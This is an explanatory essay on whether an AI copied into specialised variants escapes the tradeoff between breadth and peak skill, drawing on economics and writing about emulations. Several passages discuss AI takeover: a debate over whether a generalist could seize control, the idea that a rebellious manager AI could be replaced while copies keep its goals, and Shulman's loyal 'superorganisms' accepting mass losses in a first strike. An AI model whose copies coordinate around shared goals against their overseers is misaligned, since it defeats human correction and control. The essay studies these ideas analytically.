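# Copying a Generalist AI into Specialists as a Way Past the Tradeoff Between Breadth and Peak Skill

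## Why one mind trades breadth against peak skill, and what copying changes

A person who works at four trades usually ends up worse at each than someone who works at one. Some writers argue that an AI system escapes this tradeoff, because it can copy itself and train every copy for a different job: the group then has the breadth, and each member has a specialist's peak skill. Others reply that the cost comes back as the work of coordinating the copies, or that AIs built separately for each job will outdo the copies of one generalist. (A generalist, here, is a system competent at many kinds of task. A specialist is a system trained or instructed to do one kind especially well.)

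The tradeoff comes mostly from scarcity. A learner has limited time, loses skills that go unused, and can attend to only one hard problem at a time. *The bullseye framework*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, illustrates the tradeoff with the triathlon. Olympic triathlon winners tend not to be champion swimmers, cyclists or runners, and a lone triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the best in each sport. This is partly because triathletes split their training time three ways, and partly because they have only one body and the best build for swimming is not the best build for running. More training time would solve only the first problem.

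Writers disagree about how far minds have the "one body" problem, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks it is severe. His essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017) starts from Wolpert and Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. Hoel admits that the theorems cover all possible problems, however unlikely, so he relies on a looser principle that adapting a brain or a network to one thing makes it worse at something else. That principle needs separate evidence, because the theorems allow a mind to have many useful skills and be hopeless only at problems nobody ever meets. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the theorems are compatible with humans being better than lizards at a huge variety of things. The blogger Kaura, in *There are no free lunches,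 but organic lunches are super expensive*, adds that people who are better at one mental ability are mostly better at others too, and that lopsided savants are the exception. For people, then, the shortage of time probably explains more of the tradeoff than any conflict between skills.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, but either way each can do less alone, so they need teams. Jones found all of these changes in US patent records. The age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the average team grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch technical fields between consecutive patents.

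The same pattern holds among Nobel laureates and great inventors. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that over the twentieth century, the age at which they did their noted work rose by about six years, and the age at which they began producing major ideas rose by about eight. They did not make up the lost years by being more productive after early middle age.

Trends over decades can have many causes, including cheaper travel and communication. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis used a cleaner test, the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly released mathematics that outsiders had not seen. After 1990, teams grew more in subfields of theoretical mathematics with a lot of hidden Soviet work than in those with little. Scholars in the Soviet-rich subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised.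 Email and cheap flights presumably reached both kinds of subfield, so they are a poor explanation of the difference. However, this evidence covers only one discipline and one shock.

Changing fields has disadvantages even before a career starts. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that PhD applicants who switch discipline face a penalty in admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact later. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, so committees are evidently judging connections and fit as well as knowledge. This makes the penalty weaker evidence about skill than it first appears. The lower graduation rate is closer to what the tradeoff predicts.

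### A worked illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that skill in a field equals the square root of the hours spent practising it. A learner who spends 10,000 hours on one field reaches a skill of 100. Spending 2,500 hours on each of four fields gives a skill of 50 in each. In general, dividing a fixed number of hours equally among *n* fields leaves each skill at 1/√*n* of the peak. The generalist's four skills add up to 200, compared with the specialist's 100, so breadth is often a good choice. Specialising is better when the work goes to whoever is best, or when solving a problem requires skill above some high level.

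If four copies of the learner each spend 10,000 hours in their own field, the group reaches 100 in all four fields, using 40,000 hours in total. Four people would do the same in the same number of hours. So would one learner who forgot nothing, though at 2,000 hours a year that would take twenty years instead of five. Copying alone therefore saves calendar time, but it gives an AI no advantage over a firm with four employees.

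Copying most obviously reduces total training time. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 hours in the illustration are grounding that all four fields share, such as reading, arithmetic and general reasoning. Four people must each go through this shared part, so their total is still 40,000 hours. An AI goes through it once, and each of four copies then adds 2,000 hours of its own, for a total of 16,000. Kaura emphasizes this redundancy in human communities, where each mind has to learn the same things from scratch.

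Shared grounding also helps a generalist that never copies itself, however. With 10,000 hours, it can spend 8,000 on the grounding and 500 on each field. That puts 8,500 hours towards every field and raises its skill in each from 50 to about 92. The more the fields have in common, the fewer training hours copying takes and the less there is to gain from it. Copying helps most when the grounding takes many hours and each field also has a long final stage of its own that is worthwhile to complete.

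Other possible differences have less to do with price. Copies start with the same knowledge, so they may have less to explain to one another than four strangers would. They may also share aims more fully than employees usually do. The original AI survives unchanged, so a developer can delete a specialised copy that turns out badly and start again, whereas a person who retrains as a surgeon cannot return to their earlier self. A specialist that turns out well can itself be copied a thousand times. It might also be possible to combine what the copies have learned into one model, which nobody can do with four people.

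Copying a generalist preserves the original and avoids repeating its general training for each specialist. Whether the specialists keep the same aims, and whether their skills can be recombined, depends on how separate training changes each copy.

### What gets copied

Today's generalist AIs are neural networks, layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, staff and computing power. Training produces a very large set of numbers, and copying them reproduces the model exactly, for almost nothing by comparison.

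An instance is one running copy of a model. Each instance has its own context, the text and files it is working with, which shapes what it does without changing its weights. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights, one reading contracts while another repairs software. Copying avoids training a new model for each job, but every instance still needs computing power for as long as it runs.

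This gives a developer two ways to make a specialist. One is to put instructions and reference material into an instance's context, such as a tax code and some worked returns. The weights don't change, and the specialisation disappears along with the context. The other is to fine-tune a copy of the parent model, the original generalist, by training it further on narrower data or rewards. This produces a specialised variant with its own weights, and every instance that runs from those weights has the new skill.

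People use "copies" to mean both instances of one model and specialised variants of it, which causes a good deal of confusion. Instances are as alike as copies can be, but a context can only draw on abilities that the weights already support. Specialised variants can go further, but they become different from one another in the process. Much of the appeal of copying is that copies share knowledge and aims, while the gain in peak skill depends on their differences, so counting both benefits in full overstates what copying offers.

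### Breadth of one system and breadth of a group

An AI's breadth can also mean the range of one entity's skills or of a group's combined skills. In *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, titotal contrasts a "generalist" AI, one entity that writes, draws, does mathematics and plays chess, with a "modular" AI built like a corporation, in which a manager contracts the work out. A company can be excellent at both law and engineering without employing anybody who is good at both. Similarly, four copies that each have a skill of 100 in a different field form a group that covers all four fields, minus whatever they lose in working together, even though each copy is skilled in only one. The cells in a body and the closely related insects in a colony also take on different jobs.

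So showing that no single mind can be best at everything would not settle what a group copied from one mind could do. This matters because a well-known argument against AI takeover is about single minds.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly treats the tradeoff as an engineering maxim, "You can only have tradeoffs", and concludes that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialised agent would. Hoel agrees that specialists would outcompete any broad intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper from February 2026, similarly argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.

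A commenter on *The bullseye framework* applied this tradeoff to AI takeover. Another reader, Erich, had listed abilities that would help an AI take control and that companies will want to train anyway, including strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations. The commenter replied that an AI trying to take over would have to be close to the best at all of them. The commenter thought the chance of finding one human who outperforms 99.9% of workers in every one of these areas was astronomically low, and expected the same to hold for AIs, with a specialised system performing best in each area even if they all shared a common design, as people share a biology.

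Erich objected that AI abilities improve together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, while a person typically improves in one or a few areas in a given year. The commenter compared this to a child who gets better at everything between ten and twenty, then becomes an adult among adults who specialise. Erich asked whether the claim was that no AI would far surpass all humans, or that none would far surpass all humans and all other AIs. The commenter chose the second and agreed that an unspecialised AI might surpass the most gifted human specialists.

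That is a large concession, because the argument now protects people only if capable specialised AIs exist in each area and obstruct the generalist. Kaura had pointed out the same weakness in replying to Kelly and Hoel, arguing that an AI need not be the best possible at anything, only far better than human defences at the things that matter, and that no known principle limits AI to near human level. Kaura also thinks an artificial mind could switch its ways of thinking on and off to suit the task, so many of its tradeoffs would be temporary.

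The evidence since 2017 has gone against the stronger versions of the sceptical view. Hoel has added a postscript granting that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks, though Hoel still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that by early 2026 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to chemistry. It also described these systems as "jagged", because they failed at some basic tasks while excelling at hard ones. AIs still excel at only some tasks, but there are now many of them, and the number one person can excel at is the wrong guide to how many one system can.

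Copying raises a separate difficulty for the sceptics. In their own relay race example, the team of specialists wins, and those specialists could all be copies of one mind. Kelly's list of possible minds even includes one that can clone itself many times and one that clones itself and stays united with its clones. titotal finds a confederation of specialised AIs comforting because its parts might be too narrow to scheme, and humans could replace a rebellious manager with an obedient one at little loss. This assumes that the parts are separate tools. If they are all variants of the manager and still share its goals, replacing the manager leaves the rest of the team with those same goals.

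## The case that copying removes the tradeoff

The copying argument is older than today's AI models. Its proponents first developed it for emulations, or "ems", which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains, detailed enough to do whatever work the original person could do. An em would tire, get bored and learn slowly, as people do. If a group of ems still outperformed a group of people, it would have to be because ems are software, so they are a fairly good way to isolate what copying can do for an otherwise ordinary mind.

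### Saving the best state

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that people work far better at some hours than at others. The operators of an emulation could save its state regularly, identify the state in which it worked best, and start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up. When the copy finished, they would delete it and give its computing power to a fresh one. For jobs that take longer than the peak lasts, a copy would first learn what the job required. The operators would then save its new state and start copies from it to do the work in short pieces. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

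So far this only raises a mind's average performance to its own best. To raise that best, Shulman proposes experiments on training. Operators could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test the results, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. A human trainee surgeon goes through medical school once and never finds out whether a different teacher would have been better. Some of the discoveries would work only on the mind used in the experiments, and Shulman points out that the more of them do, the further ahead that mind's lineage gets.

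All of this involves deleting enormous numbers of copies, so it works best if the copies don't mind. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In an unregulated market, operators would keep making copies until wages barely covered the rent on the hardware. Even a modest lead in productivity would then let one lineage outbid the others, and Shulman expects superorganisms to have that lead.

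Shulman also gives a reason copies might come to care about each other. Suppose an emulation, A, splits into B and C, and A cares equally about both. A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C care equally about each other, so A has a motive to train them that way, even if A doesn't care about its own siblings.

Copies that begin with the same loyalties may still lose them as their experiences diverge. Shulman's remedy is to reset them: after a short period of work, a fresh copy of the same saved and tested state replaces each one. An organisation could staff a whole bureaucracy or army from one saved state and keep its outlook uniform in this way. (The economist Robin Hanson later answered the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a long post on the blog Overcoming Bias.)

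Resetting a copy to Monday's state every evening preserves Monday's loyalties, but it also erases whatever the copy has learned since. Operators can save a new state once a copy has learned something useful, but they then save whatever else has changed in it. They can test the new state before copying it and so decide when to accept a change, but they can't keep the knowledge and discard the rest unless they know how to edit the mind. Resetting therefore probably works well for short, self-contained jobs and poorly for jobs where most of the value comes from months of familiarity with a client or a large program.

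A version of this remedy is almost effortless with present AI models, because clearing an instance's context undoes any changes from its work. Clearing the context doesn't undo fine-tuning, though, so if fine-tuning changed a specialised variant's aims, those changed aims will remain after every reset.

### Copy clans and copied teams

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) extends the argument from emulations to digital minds in general. Raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000 over 18 years, and a person may take nearly 30 years to start doing productive work, whereas another copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala counts copying, cooperation and skill transfer as separate advantages, which is sensible because a mind could have one without the others. For instance, copied humans might cooperate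 no better than people do now.

Nick Bostrom draws similar distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that forms the body of AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Human groups waste effort because their members never want exactly the same thing. Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, to avoid this. That is nearly true by definition, since a copy clan must have a common goal. The uncertainty is whether specialised variants still count as a copy clan after months of training for different jobs.

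Bostrom also suggests that a billion copies of an AI could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each would know everything that any of them had learned in the last hour. This would require a standard format for storing knowledge, and Bostrom rules it out for the first generation of emulations. If synchronising worked for skills as well as facts, every copy could load every speciality, and there would be little reason to have specialists at all. Purpose-built modules for engineering, programming or business strategy, also on Bostrom's list, would have the same effect, because a single mind could add them without splitting. Copying may therefore not be the best way for a digital mind to avoid the tradeoff.

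The most detailed account of an economy of copies is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers would save mainly by training one em (an emulated human brain) for a job and then copying it as many times as the job requires. They would want a wide variety of trainees but little variation among workers, since they can copy the best trainee and forget the others. Most of the work would fall to "spurs", copies made at the start of a workday that end or retire by its close. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because they hardly need to rest, but, as with Shulman's resets, they give up the chance to learn from the task.

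In a talk on the book, Hanson gives the example of an em plumber. Every day, a thousand copies of the plumber each do a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. After twenty years, the surviving plumber remembers only two-hour workdays, although the copies spent nearly all their time working. Hanson also describes a designer who conceives a large system and then splits into copies, each working out the details of one part. Hanson expects this to produce larger and more coherent designs than people can manage today, when one person has the idea and others carry it out.

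Hanson's ems usually come in teams. If an em works with colleagues for a day and then ends, those colleagues will be annoyed that the surviving original doesn't remember their conversations. Copying the whole team, and ending or retiring it together, avoids this problem and preserves a combination of people that has already worked well. In mass labour markets, where employers want huge numbers of the same kind of worker, these teams almost never break up and mostly socialise internally. In niche markets, associates coordinate less about when they start and stop. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib, quotes Hanson's argument that a clan, meaning all the copies of one original human, must have at least as many members as the jobs it fills. A clan with a tenth of a market of a million workers therefore needs at least 100,000 members, so large clans will tend to serve mass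 markets and small clans will tend to serve niche ones.

Three features of Hanson's world fit poorly with the claim about a single generalist. Most wages go to about a thousand clans, so the economy's breadth comes from choosing among many different people as well as copying them. Ems also become inflexible with experience and, after perhaps a century of subjective working life, have to retire in favour of younger versions with newer training, so no copy can remain a specialist indefinitely. Finally, Hanson assumes that ems are opaque, so an operator can copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but can't transfer one em's musical skill to another. He discusses merging minds only as a variation on the main scenario.

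Caplan agrees that copied teams would help productive firms displace unproductive ones, but finds Hanson's premises about motivation implausible. He expects ems to be more like robots, working for their human owners and with no reason to form clans. On that view, the copies could still share their owners' purpose.

### Firms made of copies

By the mid-2020s, writers were applying the argument to successors to today's AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included copying in a 2024 definition of "powerful AI" and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A developer could reuse the computers that trained such a model to run millions of instances. These could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and some groups might be fine-tuned for particular tasks.

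The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), goes much further, though with only 25% confidence that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Dwarkesh imagines a company made up entirely of AIs that can do basically anything a person can. It could have a million copies of its best engineer, all with the same judgement and tacit knowledge. Because it would spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could give each of them a depth of expertise that would be absurdly expensive to give one employee. It could copy whole small teams that had succeeded and set them to work on a thousand projects. Copies of one chief executive could replace every middle manager, and Dwarkesh thinks the company would then be much more like the product of a single mind.

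Dwarkesh adds to Shulman and Hanson the idea of a central AI that would keep producing specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learned. The essay calls it "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. Many of the copies would be distilled, meaning that the firm would train a smaller and cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. Their knowledge could return as written summaries, as the internal representations that models compute with, or as direct edits to the central model's weights. Dwarkesh expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Reabsorbing the copies' knowledge is the boldest part of the essay and relies most on future technology. Developers already have some methods for combining separately trained skills in one model, but absorbing everything that millions of workers learn is far more ambitious.

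Dwarkesh also thinks the copies would vary a lot in skills, tacit knowledge and function, because complex skills seem to take up many weights. They would vary much less in facts, because facts take up so little space. Llama-7B, a small model with 7 billion weights, already contains more information about particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows. If a human-level AI needs more than a trillion weights, 7 billion is under 1% of them, so a plumbing specialist would free up little space by dropping the physics.

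If this is right, specialised copies would avoid part of the burden Jones found among inventors, because they could share nearly all of their facts and differ mainly in their skills. But Dwarkesh only suspects that skills take more resources than facts, and the Llama-7B example is about facts.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Copying a trained mind is cheap, and the copy is exact.
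2. A developer pays for a speciality once, however many copies then use it.
3. A copy can specialise without any loss to the parent.
4. The copies can act together.
5. What the copies learn can return to one model.

Premises 1 and 3 are the most secure for today's models, since a developer can copy the weights exactly and keep the original. Premise 2 holds until the speciality goes out of date. Tax law changes every year, so a developer who wants a current tax specialist has to pay for some of the training again.

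Premises 4 and 5 are predictions about how copies will behave and what developers will learn to do with them. Shulman and Bostrom rely heavily on premise 4, and Dwarkesh on both. The two premises are also in some tension, at least in Shulman's version, because frequent resets keep the copies' aims similar by discarding most of what they learn, and premise 5 would bring that learning back.

### What a speciality costs per copy

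Premise 2 favours common jobs much more than rare ones. Suppose it costs $5 million to turn a parent model into an excellent specialist. That comes to $100 a copy if the job employs 50,000 copies, but $1 million a copy if it employs only five.

Suppose that each specialist, over its useful life, does work worth $20,000 more than the unspecialised parent would do in the same job. The training then pays for itself once there are 250 copies. In the common job, the developer gains $1 billion from an outlay of $5 million. In the rare job, it recovers only $100,000 of the $5 million, so it would do better to give the parent some reference material and accept a lower level of skill. Copying therefore gives the group peak skill only in fields with enough work to cover the cost of training.

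Cheaper training would make the rare job worth training for too. If the same specialisation cost $50,000, that would be $10,000 for each of the five copies. People aren't any better off in rare jobs, since each of the five workers would need their own training. In a niche, the AI loses most of its advantage over people but isn't at a disadvantage.

The gap between common and rare jobs may be wider than the cost per copy suggests, because a bigger market also justifies better training. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, models an AI's output as proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ. *T* is the computing power used to train the model, *I* is the computing power used to run it, and *c* measures how well extra training substitutes for extra running. Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.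 If *c* is 1, doubling both *T* and *I* quadruples output because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive for the computing power it uses.

Erdil and Besiroglu were writing about whole models. If the same formula holds for training a speciality, and *c* is 1, a developer with a fixed budget gets the most output by spending half on training and half on running, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. A common job with ten times the budget of a rare one then gets ten times as much of both and produces a hundred times the output, which is ten times as much per unit of computing power.

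This can't continue indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu note that techniques for trading training compute against running compute usually work over only a few orders of magnitude, and that beyond some level more training stops helping with a given task. A very common job might reach that level early, and a less common one could then begin to catch up.

### Breadth with peak skill, or a single actor

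If premises 1 to 3 hold, a group will have both breadth and specialist skill, even if its members never communicate. Premise 2 determines how many fields are worth covering. Projects that need several skills at once also require some cooperation, but people can cooperate well enough without sharing the same goals in life, as surgeons, nurses and accountants do in a hospital.

The argument also needs an assumption that isn't among its five premises, that one parent is a good enough starting point for peak skill in every job. Premise 3 protects the parent but doesn't establish how good the copy becomes. If variants of a generalist level off below what a developer could achieve by building a specialist from scratch, the group will have breadth but still lose to the best in each field. Hanson's economy mostly avoids this problem because it can choose a different human original for each kind of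 work. Dwarkesh makes a similar allowance, since a firm could use someone else as the template wherever its star wasn't the best. Both are good answers for an economy that can copy many minds, but they give up the claim that one generalist is enough.

For the copies to form a single unified actor, premise 4 must hold in a much stronger form than a hospital needs. The copies would have to follow one plan for the same ends, even when a copy could gain by defecting or its training had given it different standards from the rest. Premise 5 is less essential. Shulman's superorganism is unified without merging the copies' memories, but it learns only through the few states that its operators choose to save. Dwarkesh's firm does need premise 5, because it would learn from every copy while remaining one mind. Amodei's definition requires only that copies collaborate as well as people do. Such copies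 would be an enormous workforce of specialists, but not necessarily a single agent.

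## The case that copying moves the cost into coordination

Hanson expects copies to fill most jobs in an economy of emulations, but he doesn't expect them to act as one mind. He argued in an October 2011 reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias that copies stop being interchangeable once they adapt to different jobs, and that making them work together then takes resources. On this view, copying turns the cost of breadth into a coordination cost, which is what a group spends on dividing work, passing on information, checking results and combining them.

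### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson doubts that values separate neatly from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He thinks Shulman instead pictures a mind's values as a small file that never changes. On that picture, working out how to act on the values may take a lot of work, but storing them takes little space, so a large organisation can put the same file into every part of itself.

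A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman’s recent paper* objected that the parts need not evolve independently, because information is easy to send and designers will build the parts to pool it. Hanson answered that by "independently" he meant only that nobody could predict one part perfectly from the others. That is true of almost any two workers, so the clarified claim is too weak for his argument, which needs differences large enough that someone has to go looking for them.

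Hanson's point about merging is stronger. Shulman's resets restore every copy from one saved state. Hanson replies that copies doing different tasks will adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations into a single mind. The organisation must then choose which copy to save, which brings back the tradeoff between breadth and peak skill. The copy with the best average across all tasks may be much worse at each one than the best copy for that task.

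An organisation could avoid this choice by saving a separate state for every job. But with 500 jobs, it would have to test the loyalties of 500 minds, and test each one again after every update. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the emulation's software. Neither writer estimates what this testing would cost.

Hanson also says that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. For example, two friends who badly want to meet can wait at different stations. He adds that species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones, so a firm is more united than a nation. This evidence is only suggestive, because no firm or nation has been able to copy its members.

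Hanson suspects that making human minds more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long fitted them for loyal teams. This is a reasonable worry about emulated people, but it applies less to an AI that evolution never shaped in this way.

Finally, Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values. The threat of starvation pushed farmers to use resources well without any devotion to a superorganism. An em could agree, before it is created, to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay its way. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among siblings would add little cost.

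This is convincing for ordinary production but less so for war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would refuse to launch it, and it is hard to think of a contract that would persuade them. A superorganism might treat the losses as little different from everyday deletion.

*Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, an essay on LessWrong, takes nearly the opposite view to Hanson's, suggesting that advanced AIs may coordinate without contracts. Minds could split and merge, and an AI that had mastered contract law could send the relevant weights to another like a file. A commenter wondered whether this would still hold once AIs keep learning as they work. This doubt is similar to Hanson's about merging, because the more two models have diverged, the less likely one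 can use the other's weights.

Hanson added a concession to his post that a labour market for software-like ems will have some natural efficient scale of training, at which all the workers doing some range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained em. These copies will agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. He sees no particular reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales. Both writers therefore expect blocs of like-minded copies, but they disagree about whether a bloc would be the size of an occupation or of a civilisation.

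Hanson later compared copies with families in *Beware Extended Family*, which argues that the industrial world grew rich in large part by weakening extended families. In most farming cultures, clans organised production, marriage, law and insurance, and their members felt little obligation to treat outsiders fairly. Industry needed people who would move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, so industrial societies gave up some of the cooperation within clans to gain flexibility and specialisation. Hanson expects the same tradeoff in an em economy, where firms that relied heavily on one clan of copies would risk nepotism and poor matches between skills and jobs.

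The comparison between copy clans and families works well for nepotism, because a manager choosing between a copy of itself and a stranger would clearly favour the copy. It works less well for skills, because a family is limited to the children it has, while a clan can train another copy for any job the original has the talent to do. Hanson also thinks that prisoner's dilemma failures, in which each side gains by letting the other down, are a tiny fraction of what goes wrong in a modern economy. If so, even perfectly loyal copies would fix only a small part of the problem.

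### What limits specialisation among people

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far workers specialise. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that coordination costs are more often the limit. They point out that most cities have many paediatricians with similar skills who compete for the same patients. If market size were the limit, each would specialise in a different childhood disease. But parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to go from one narrow specialist to the next. Some paediatricians do specialise in liver disease or cancer, where the extra knowledge is worth the trouble.

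Similarly, a historian who specialized in only a few years of history would know those years better, but would have to keep consulting colleagues who studied the years before and after. Becker and Murphy admit that a defender of Smith could reinterpret such examples, for instance by saying that the specialists differ in quality or serve separate local markets. The examples make their view plausible but are not a test of it.

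In one of their cases, economists and lawyers who study the same questions have to coordinate, and some avoid this by taking degrees in both subjects. Joint degrees are less common in health economics because a medical degree costs so much more than a law degree. If one AI model can hold both skills well, copying makes it cheap to give both to every copy. Cheap training could therefore, oddly, lead to fewer specialists where handing work over takes a lot of effort.

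More knowledge increases specialisation, as Jones argued about inventors. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. They attribute the growth of specialisation mainly to growing knowledge and falling coordination costs.

Firms can also reduce the coordination they need by deciding who takes problems to whom. In the knowledge hierarchies that the economist Luis Garicano has modelled, production workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass harder ones up to specialised problem solvers, so experts spend their time only on problems that require their expertise. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that this arrangement raises the legal industry's output by at least 30%.

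Such hierarchies make sense because expert time is scarce. If a firm could run a copy of the expert as cheaply as a copy of the novice, it might as well use the expert for every case. If the expert is a larger model that costs much more to run, cheaper copies should still handle the routine cases and pass up the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), which builds on this line of work, finds that when a basic autonomous AI becomes available, the most knowledgeable human problem solvers switch to using it for routine production, so the hierarchy survives with AI at the bottom.

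A hierarchy works best when one person can solve the whole problem once it reaches them. Large projects are harder because the parts have to fit together. The classic account for software is *The Mythical Man-Month*, by the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1974). Brooks's law, which he calls an outrageous oversimplification, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, usually from someone who would otherwise be working. And if each of *n* workers has to coordinate with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is three pairs for three workers, six for four and 45 for ten.

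Brooks cites figures that Joel Aron collected at IBM on nine large systems. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions, 5,000 on systems with some and 1,500 on systems with many. Communication probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since systems with many interactions are presumably harder to write as well. Brooks is unsure how much of the variation in data from Bell Labs comes from complexity and how much from the number of people. He also reports that even programmers working alone took less than a quarter as long to write a program half the size. So part of the slowdown that seems to come from teamwork comes from complexity, which would slow a single mind too.

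Good design can remove many of the communication links. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes a 2009 study by Capiluppi and Adams of KDE, a free-software project whose 300 developers needed no more communication than its first ten had. Defenders of free software credit modular code, which lets people work on separate parts without consulting everyone else. But Capiluppi and Adams concluded that Brooks's law still applied among the core developers.

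### How cheaper coordination changes the best team

A small model shows what would happen if copying made coordination much cheaper. The numbers are only an illustration, but the form is Becker and Murphy's. Suppose that each member of a team of *n* specialists produces 100√*n*, because a larger team lets everyone specialise more narrowly. Suppose also that coordination costs each member λ*n*, where λ is the cost of dealing with one colleague. This is roughly Brooks's case, in which everybody deals with everybody else. Each member's net output is then

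100√*n* − λ*n*,

which is highest when √*n* = 50/λ.

If λ is 5, the best team has 100 members, and each produces 1,000, loses 500 to coordination and keeps 500. If copying cuts λ to 0.5, the best team has 10,000 members, and each produces 10,000, loses 5,000 to coordination and keeps 5,000.

Dealing with a colleague now takes a tenth of the effort it did, but coordination still takes half of gross output because the team has been able to grow and specialise further. Had it stayed at 100 members, coordination would have taken only 5% of output, but each member would have had 950 left instead of 5,000. A company of copies that put half its effort into coordination might therefore be coordinating very well.

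The constant share of one half depends on the formulas. If output per member grows as *n* to the power θ, and the output lost to coordination per member grows as *n* to a larger power β, the best team loses a fraction θ/β of its gross output to coordination, whatever the value of λ. In the illustration, θ is ½ and β is 1. If the loss per member grew as *n*² instead, the share would be a quarter, and cutting that loss tenfold at every team size would make the best team only about 4.6 times larger.

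The share can also fall. If a job divides into only 100 useful specialities, the team has no reason to grow, so easier coordination lowers the share from 50% to 5%. In that case the amount of work available sets the limit, as Smith argued.

Members could instead deal only with a central office, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out needs just one link per member. Each member's coordination work then need not grow with the size of the team, although the office has to deal with everybody.

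### Which of these costs copying removes

People find it hard to coordinate for five main reasons: their interests conflict, they speak slowly, they take a long time to train, their tasks depend on one another, and information is scattered among them. Copying helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Copying should help a lot with conflicting interests. Becker and Murphy note that workers have more reason to shirk when they get a smaller share of the output, and that anyone doing an essential task can demand more money by threatening to withhold their work. They argue that in traditional societies, affection within families reduced both problems and so made extensive specialisation easier. Copies that really shared their aims should avoid these problems at least as well as families did.

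Wei Dai's post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* takes this furthest. If every worker in a company were an AI that faithfully served the chief executive, the company would no longer need to monitor its staff, and unequal information would no longer cause deals to fail. Dai thinks this would eliminate almost all internal coordination costs and let companies grow far larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy.

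However, Dai lists only the costs that come from differences in values, and assumes that these are nearly all of the coordination costs. Hanson thinks failures to cooperate are a tiny fraction of what goes wrong. Neither gives a measurement, but Brooks's account somewhat favours Hanson, since the programmers he describes miss their deadlines even though they agree on what they are trying to build. Some conflict would also move from inside the firm to its relations with shareholders. Dwarkesh expects this conflict to be worse, because the AIs running a company would know everything about it and the shareholders would know "roughly nothing".

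Slow speech matters less for any kind of software. AIs from different developers could also exchange messages quickly, so the only communication advantage specific to copying is what identical minds add, such as the ability to send internal representations that another copy can use directly. Faster messages reduce λ, but each recipient still has to process them. Dwarkesh suggests that AI firms may want to keep a narrow channel, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

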